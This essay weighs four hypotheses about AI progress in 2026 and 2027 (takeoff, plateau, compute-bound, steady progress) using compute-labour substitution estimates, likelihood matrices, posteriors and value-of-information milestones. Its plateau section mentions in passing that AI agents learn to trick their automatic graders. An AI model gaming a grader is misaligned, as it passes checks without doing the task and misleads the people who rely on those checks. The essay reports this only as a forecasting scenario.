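Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a company that keeps its costs as low as possible will raise its ratio of computing to labour by σ%. When σ is above 1, computing and labour are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and at 0 a company needs them in fixed proportions, like drivers and buses.

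A standard formula shows what is at stake. If computing C and labour L start at 1 and have equal weight, then

research effort = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Keeping C at 1 and increasing only the labour gives these results (the rows for 0 and 1 are the limits of the formula):

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
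| 0.89 | 7 | about 270 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025) point out in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that when σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. Endless acceleration would then require ideas to get so much easier to find as algorithms improve that a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. But the ceiling can be high. If σ is 0.89, a takeoff could multiply research effort many times before a lack of chips stopped it.

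The estimate of σ is based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of computing and staff between 2014 and 2024, as computing became much cheaper relative to wages. The data cover 27 company-years. A straightforward comparison gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, computing and labour are strong substitutes, which favours the takeoff hypothesis.

However, experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. This gave a σ of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value that means fixed proportions. The two results conflict because the price of computing fell but the largest models grew even faster, so each large experiment became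 more expensive.

The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, that 90% of research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A different ratio wouldn't change either value of σ if it were the same for every company and year, but a ratio that drifted over the decade could change both.

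The first estimate isn't secure either, because it falls to 0.89 when the price of computing is calculated another way. Whitfill and Wu call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but their argument depends on whether the estimate is above or below 1, and 0.89 is on the other side, though its margin of error includes 1. Both later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which describes the earlier findings as inconclusive. It suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

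A second argument for compute-bound progress, which doesn't depend on σ, is that some algorithms help only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Gundlach and others which found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. They illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising algorithm quality to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, while doubling compute as well raises it to 400. In such a world, AI researchers could discover much better algorithms that would be of no use until someone built a bigger data centre.

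Companies may get around both problems by learning to predict the results of large experiments from small ones or, as Lifland suggests, by turning to research that needs fewer chips. The argument for the compute-bound hypothesis is persuasive, but there are no good estimates yet of how much compute constrains progress.

### The case for a plateau

In the Centre for Future Generations' "Plateau" scenario, AI companies have used up the high-quality text on the internet, and artificial data turn out to be expensive and ineffective. Companies train AI agents with automatic graders, but the agents learn to trick the graders, and each field needs its own grader. The Centre presents this scenario as a possibility to plan for, not a prediction. AI capabilities were still rising quickly in late 2026, so the scenario's dates were wrong, but these obstacles could still cause a plateau later.

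The data argument has some independent support. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most of the progress people credit to algorithms comes from better data. Some of those gains, such as those from filtering bad text out of the training set, seem to be available only once. Data for later stages of training may be easier to expand, and AI could help produce it. Other researchers argue that most algorithmic progress lets a model do more with the same data, in which case a data shortage would matter less.

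Progress could also slow because AI improves only some parts of the process. Suppose training a model involves two procedures that each cost $50 million, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further improvements to that procedure can save at most another $0.5 million. Some procedures also have a natural limit. For example, a program that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", which could look like the start of a takeoff before they fade.

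Open-ended work may be the most serious obstacle. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI researchers will get very good at raising benchmark scores but remain less effective at major breakthroughs, or at anything that requires vision. Kokotajlo, who expects a takeoff, also takes seriously that current AI doesn't learn continually on the job as people do and needs far more examples. But he points out that critics have spent ten years naming limitations that AI then overcame. That record is a good reason to doubt confident claims that a particular obstacle will stop AI, but a weaker reason to think that no obstacle will.

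The AI Futures Project's model is of little use here because it assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Lifland thinks that modelling data properly would probably move the forecast for automated coding a little later.

### Wordings that exclude one another

These three futures overlap as people usually describe them. A run of the AI Futures Project's model that takes off and then slows for lack of chips is an example of both takeoff and compute-bound progress. In the Centre's plateau, data runs out and investors withdraw their money, but less money means fewer chips, which would slow progress in a compute-bound world too. An economic version of the feedback loop, in which better AI earns more revenue and the revenue buys more chips, could look exactly like takeoff on a graph of capabilities.

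The hypotheses in a matrix must be mutually exclusive, as the versions below are. They describe progress in 2026 and 2027, measured in points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the average for 2024 and 2025 as the baseline. The "expected gain" is the baseline adjusted for any change in how often computing power doubles, so if it doubles half as often, the expected gain is half the baseline.

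| Hypothesis | Main driver or limit | What happens in 2026 and 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | AI's own research | The yearly gain is at least 1.5 times both the baseline and the expected gain, mostly because of research done by AI |
| Plateau | Limits of data or method | The yearly gain is at most half the baseline and at most half the expected gain, while computing power keeps growing |
| Compute-bound | Chips for training and experiments | The yearly gain is more than 0.5 and less than 1.5 times the expected gain, and doubling the chips would help more than doubling the research labour |
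| Steady progress or anything else | Any other driver, or several together | None of the above |

Each outcome fits exactly one row, and the last row covers any outcome the others don't. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the index rose by 12 points a year in the baseline period while computing power doubled twice a year.

| Doublings of computing power a year | Expected gain | Actual gain | Hypothesis |
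|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 24 | Takeoff, if AI's research is the main cause |
| 3 | 18 | 18 | Compute-bound, if chips matter more than labour |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | Compute-bound, if chips matter more than labour |
| 2 | 12 | 5 | Plateau |
| 1 | 6 | 12 | Steady progress |

Someone looking only at the gains might call the second case a takeoff and the third a plateau.

The cut-offs of 0.5 and 1.5 are arbitrary, and others would work as well if the analyst fixes them before looking at the evidence. The choice of index matters more. If most of its benchmarks have answers a computer can check, the index could keep rising while AI made no progress on open-ended work. An analyst who cares mainly about open-ended work needs a different measure and a separate matrix.

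This version of takeoff is easier to satisfy than the one economists have studied, because the acceleration doesn't have to sustain itself. One example is the loop that eventually makes progress in algorithms 2.5 times as fast. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in AI's time horizon and computing power for the rest. If the index behaves similarly, the overall pace would be .46 × 2.5 + .54, or about 1.7 times what it was, which is enough for the takeoff column if it happens soon enough.

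The period is also short enough that a forecaster can favor one hypothesis within it and expect another to hold later. Kokotajlo's April median for automated coding was mid-2028, after the period ends. Someone who expects a takeoff in 2029 can consistently say that progress is compute-bound for now. If a takeoff began in 2027 and ran out of chips in 2029, "takeoff" would be right in this matrix and "compute-bound" might be right in a later one.

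Nobody can say how probable a piece of evidence is if "anything else" is true, so the fourth column is best rated as steady progress, with people, data and chips all contributing and the pace staying close to the baseline. A vague column would have an unfair advantage in a count of minuses, because little evidence would contradict it. The analyst can set aside a few percent of probability for surprises before reading the matrix.

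None of the four columns covers jobs, productivity or economic growth, which are a separate question. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in November 2026 that AI capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Cunningham and colleagues likewise describe an acceleration confined to the narrow skills that AI research needs, with little effect on the wider economy. The Centre's plateau includes slow adoption by businesses, but that could happen under any of the four hypotheses, so weak productivity figures would do little to distinguish them.

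## Reading the AI matrix and setting milestones

The matrix below rates five items of evidence against the four hypotheses about AI progress in 2026 and 2027. The likelihoods are rough judgements, and readers who disagree can change them and redo the arithmetic.

| Evidence | Takeoff | Plateau | Compute-bound | Steady progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR estimates that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, mostly because of AI | .50 | .05 | .15 | .15 |
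| The best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, rises from 40% to 94% in nine months | .70 | .10 | .50 | .50 |
| AI apparently solves a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize), and it solves hundreds of other open problems in mathematics | .50 | .05 | .25 | .25 |
| AI's time horizon reaches three hours in April 2026 | .60 | .10 | .50 | .50 |
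| New training algorithms help large models more than small ones | .25 | .30 | .60 | .40 |

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. The results on mathematics and the time horizon (here the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time) come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The last row is the finding by Gundlach and others that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

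The three capability results are spectacular, but they support takeoff less than one might expect, because takeoff requires gains at least 1.5 times the average for 2024 and 2025, when progress was already fast. Todd says his forecasts were too low mainly because he expected the fast trend since 2024 to partly fade, though he also gave too little weight to further acceleration. The trend continued, which is about what compute-bound and steady progress predict. The results would be very surprising only under plateau.

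### The count and the posteriors

The ACH count scores a likelihood of .10 or less as −2, one above .10 and up to .25 as −1, and anything higher as 0. For the posteriors, the takeoff column's product is .50 × .70 × .50 × .60 × .25 = .02625, and the products of all four columns add up to about .0356.

| | Takeoff | Plateau | Compute-bound | Steady progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of minuses | −1 | −8 | −2 | −2 |
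| Column multiplied together | .02625 | .0000075 | .005625 | .00375 |
| Posterior with equal priors (rounded) | 74% | under 1% | 16% | 11% |

Both methods rank takeoff first and plateau last. The middle two hypotheses tie in the count, but compute-bound progress leads by 3 to 2 in the posteriors. This difference comes entirely from the row on algorithms, where the probabilities of .60 and .40 are both too high to be marked with a minus.

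The count is also a poor guide to the size of the lead. Takeoff is ahead of compute-bound progress by a single minus, which could correspond to almost any odds. The likelihoods give odds of 4.7 to 1.

### Counting shared evidence once

The two mathematics results aren't independent. A model that scores 94% on FrontierMath is much more likely to solve open problems, whichever hypothesis is true. Keeping only the row on open problems, which separates the hypotheses better, lowers the probability of takeoff from 74% to 67%.

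The time horizon may belong in the same group, because it also mostly measures tasks whose answers a computer can check. If we count only the open problems row out of the three, the probability of takeoff falls to 62%. Dropping two of the five rows changes the result only slightly because those rows mainly counted against plateau, whose probability was already close to zero.

### Removing the most influential row

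Heuer's sixth step is to ask what would happen if the few items that drive the conclusion were wrong. In this matrix, the item to test is METR's estimate. With that estimate removed and mathematics counted once, takeoff and compute-bound progress tie at 37%, steady progress gets 25% and plateau gets 1%. In the count, the first three hypotheses tie at −1 and plateau scores −4.

This row is worth testing because it is one evaluator's estimate for one company, and METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, it contributes about 1.7-fold (2 to the power of 0.8), but this could be between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold. The takeoff column requires at least 1.5, sustained over two years.

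In the matrix, the estimate is 3.3 times as probable under takeoff as under compute-bound or steady progress. A sceptic could bring takeoff below 50% without rejecting the estimate altogether, by judging it less than about 1.7 times as probable under takeoff as under the other hypotheses.

### Two other sets of priors

Equal priors are convenient, but informed people don't hold them, and they also disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement among the experts in a large panel accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. So it makes sense to try priors from people who disagree.

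The panel can supply one set. According to its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert in 2025 gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, leaving 49% for something in between. That translates very roughly to 23% for takeoff, 28% for plateau and 24.5% each for compute-bound and steady progress. The match is loose because the panel's scenarios describe what AI can do in 2030, not what drives it. Also, the experts were estimating what share of panellists would pick each scenario in 2030, so their answers aren't strictly probabilities.

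Kokotajlo is much more bullish. In August 2026, according to Lifland and colleagues, he gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Using 50% as the prior for takeoff is generous, since the matrix covers only 2026 and 2027. The other three hypotheses can share the remaining 50% equally. The time-horizon row has to be left out because Kokotajlo had already used that trend. In April, he cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

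By November, Kokotajlo and his co-authors all thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027. That newer forecast would make a bad prior here because METR's estimate prompted it, so the matrix would count the estimate twice.

All the results below count mathematics once.

| Priors | METR's estimate | Takeoff | Plateau | Compute-bound | Steady progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Included | 67% | under 1% | 20% | 13% |
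| Equal | Removed | 37% | 1% | 37% | 25% |
| Expert panel | Included | 65% | under 1% | 21% | 14% |
| Expert panel | Removed | 36% | 1% | 38% | 25% |
| Kokotajlo | Included | 83% | under 1% | 10% | 7% |
| Kokotajlo | Removed | 59% | 2% | 23% | 16% |

### The catch-all column

The fourth column is supposed to cover "anything else" as well as steady progress, but its likelihoods are for steady progress only. Suppose an analyst adds a fifth column for explanations nobody has thought of and gives it a prior of 5%. With equal priors for the other four columns and mathematics counted once, the new column's posterior depends almost entirely on the likelihoods assigned to it. The posterior is close to zero if each of the four items has a probability of 10% under the unknown explanation, 19% if each has a probability of 50%, and 79%, the highest in the matrix, if all four are certain.

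Nobody can choose between those figures, so it is better to leave the 5% reserve out of the calculation. The other results then shrink slightly, and takeoff falls from 67% to 63%. The odds of takeoff over compute-bound progress stay at 3.3 to 1 however large the reserve is.

The result also depends on how the analyst divides up the known possibilities. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. Compute-bound and steady progress would usually both count as "continued". When METR's estimate is left out, giving each of those three trajectories a prior of one third, instead of giving each of the four columns a quarter, raises the probability of takeoff from 37% to 54% on the same evidence.

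### Which conclusions hold up

Plateau comes last in every version and never gets above 3%. With equal priors and METR's estimate removed, doubling its likelihoods for the open problems and the time horizon still leaves it at 3%. A simpler argument against Plateau, which doesn't need the matrix, is that if the Epoch Capabilities Index rose as much in 2026 as in an average baseline year, it would have to stop rising in 2027 for the average annual rise over the two years to fall to half the baseline.

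This conclusion covers only 2026 and 2027. Progress could still level off in 2028. Most of the capability evidence comes from mathematics and programming, so it might not show a stall in open-ended work.

Takeoff's first place is much less secure. It depends on METR's estimate, or on a prior that already favoured takeoff. The definition of takeoff is also demanding, because if 2026 was an average year, the index would have to rise at twice the baseline rate in 2027 to bring the two-year average up to 1.5 times the baseline. The order of compute-bound and steady progress is even less secure, because it depends only on the row about algorithms.

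### Why thresholds need to be on record

Heuer's last step is to name milestones, observations that would change the relative probabilities of the hypotheses. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends choosing them in advance because they are then harder to explain away when they happen.

Todd's review of his own forecasts illustrates the difference this makes. In March 2025 he published some figures for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued, but didn't present them as formal forecasts. He now judges that about three were on track and "three or four" were too slow. Later that year he made formal forecasts, with dates and ranges, for the expert panel. Of the five he has scored, three were within his range and two were much too slow.

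One of the misses was FrontierMath. Todd had forecast 32% by the end of 2026, more than most people expected, and AI reached 94% by September. The other was LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, where he forecast 23% by the end of 2026 and AI reached 53% a year early. Someone who had only predicted "strong progress in mathematics and coding" could now claim to have been right.

The forecasts for open mathematical problems seem to have been further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. Todd's estimate was 7% by the end of 2027. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

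Todd says almost everyone underestimated AI, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a more favorable assessment of forecasters. The median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts for several other benchmarks were fairly close, though the one for Cybench was 20 percentage points too low. These findings are compatible, since they cover different questions, people and periods. But someone who chose which questions to score after seeing the results could reach either conclusion.

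The scoring method also needs to be on record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their scenario's numerical predictions. Progress was 58% to 66% of the predicted pace when they averaged by category, 75% when they averaged the individual predictions, and 84% when they took the median of those predictions. They explain why they prefer the lower figures, but a less careful forecaster could pick the most flattering one.

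Choosing a good scale helps too. Todd points out that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. FrontierMath would be a poor milestone for 2027 because a benchmark at 94% has almost no room left to show an acceleration.

### How informative a milestone is

A milestone can be perfectly clear and still be useless, if it almost never happens or wouldn't change anyone's mind. Researchers measure its usefulness by value of information, the amount of uncertainty that learning the answer would remove on average:

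value of information = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is the sum of each hypothesis's probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the minus sign dropped. The starting point is the cautious result of 37%, 1%, 37% and 25%, which has an entropy of 1.63 bits.

Suppose the milestone is that the Epoch Capabilities Index rises at 1.5 times its baseline rate in the first half of 2027, and that the probability of this is .75 under takeoff, .01 under plateau, .20 under compute-bound progress and .10 under steady progress. The overall chance of a "yes" is 38%. A "yes" would raise the probability of takeoff to 74% and leave 1.05 bits of uncertainty, while a "no" would lower it to 15% and leave 1.54 bits. The average, weighted by the chance of each answer, is 1.36 bits, so checking the milestone would remove an average of 0.27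 bits, or 17% of the original uncertainty.

By contrast, a dramatic event might have a 2% chance under takeoff and a 0.02% chance under everything else. The likelihood ratio is 100, so seeing the event would almost settle the matter. But it probably won't happen, so its value is only about 0.01 bits, roughly one twenty-seventh as much. Likelihood ratios are right for weighing evidence we already have, but choosing what to watch also requires considering how likely each event is.

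In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used value of information to test a way of finding good questions. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked which earlier events would significantly change that probability, counting only events with at least a 10% chance. From these interviews they wrote 75 questions with precise conditions. Eight superforecasters estimated the probability of each event and how much it would change their forecast.

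The researchers compared 13 of these interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular questions. Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference.

With only eight raters, the exact multiple is uncertain. The ratings also measure how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will. Superforecasters tended to find questions about concrete harms most informative, while experts favored questions about advanced capabilities and alignment. The method is still worth copying because it makes people first name events that would change their minds and only then write questions.

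*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction markets, where people bet on future events, instead of relying on people's expectations. Eight language models each proposed a related question for each of 293 market questions. The researchers then measured how far the market's probability moved when the proposed question was answered. Questions from the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits of movement, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen moment and 0.129 for the largest move picked in hindsight.

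These models are no longer the best available, and scores rose with general capability. A more lasting lesson is that a small change in a question's wording can greatly change how much the answer moves a forecast. One market was on whether the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One model's question was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether they would both arrest and charge one. The arrests moved the market by 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later and moved it by only 0.002 bits, because traders already expected them.

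### Five milestones for 2027

These milestones follow the same approach. The figure under each hypothesis is the probability of a "yes" if that hypothesis is true. The last column shows the share of uncertainty each milestone would remove on average, again starting from probabilities of 37%, 1%, 37% and 25% for the hypotheses.

| Measure and threshold | Date | Takeoff | Plateau | Compute-bound | Steady progress | Uncertainty removed |
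|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Epoch Capabilities Index rises at least 1.5 times as fast as its 2024–25 average | January to June 2027 | .75 | .01 | .20 | .10 | 17% |
| If computing power doubles at most two thirds as often as in 2024–25, the index still gains at least its 2024–25 yearly average | All of 2027 | .90 | .05 | .15 | .50 | 21%, if growth slows |
| An outside evaluator estimates that AI has made progress at least 1.5 times as fast at a leading company other than Anthropic | By 30 June 2027 | .60 | .05 | .20 | .20 | 7% |
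| Most research managers surveyed at three leading companies expect more from doubling chips than from doubling researchers | By 30 September 2027 | .50 | .30 | .80 | .40 | 6% |
| A model scores at least four times the random-timing baseline on new CruxBench questions | By 31 December 2027 | .45 | .10 | .25 | .25 | 2% |

The milestone on slower growth in computing power best distinguishes takeoff from compute-bound progress. In the earlier invented example, the index gained 12 points a year while computing power doubled twice a year. If computing power now doubles only 1.33 times a year, the index should gain around 8 points a year in a compute-bound world. In a takeoff, AI's own research should make up for the slower growth in computing power and raise the gain to 18 or more. A gain of 12 or more would put the probability of takeoff at 65% and of compute-bound progress at 11%. A gain below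 12 would put compute-bound progress at 65% and takeoff at 8%.

People who expect a takeoff accept that chips matter. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and human labour to slow, which they think would slow progress if AI added nothing to research. The disagreement is over whether AI's contribution will be large enough to offset this slowdown.

Growth in computing power may not slow in 2027, in which case the analyst would learn nothing from the test. If the chance of a slowdown is one in three, the milestone's value drops from 21% to about 7%. New chips also take time to affect released models, so the effects of a slowdown late in the year might not show by December. Finally, the analyst should count only slowdowns caused by supply problems, such as a shortage of chips or electricity. If investors cut spending because new models had disappointed them, the slowdown would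 be a result of weak progress.

One milestone covers a second company because so much depends on METR's estimate for Anthropic. Programmers' speed would be easier to measure than a company's overall pace, but it wouldn't distinguish takeoff from compute-bound progress, because faster coding doesn't shorten the wait for chips. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer programmers' speed to the time horizon for predicting when AI will automate coding, because nobody knows what time horizon automation would require, or whether any finite one would be enough.

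The managers' survey, based on a suggestion by Cunningham and colleagues, is the only one of the five that directly tests whether chips matter more than labour. Managers may be wrong about this, or may have reasons to ask for more chips, so the probabilities are not extreme. CruxBench does little to distinguish these hypotheses, but it covers a skill with no answer key, where the index might miss a stall.

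An analyst can't simply multiply all five results. The index's gain from January to June is part of its gain for the year, so an analyst who has already used the half-year result needs to re-estimate the full-year probabilities before using the full-year result too.

It would also be better if the probabilities came from several people. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel, has already asked closely related questions in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, designed around the idea that AI-driven research could cause an explosion in capabilities. In 2026 it also began repeating earlier questions to see how answers change, as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains. Panellists could estimate each milestone's probability under all four hypotheses now, and the institute could ask them again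 after each deadline how probable they think each hypothesis is. That would show whether they change their minds as much as their own estimates imply they should.
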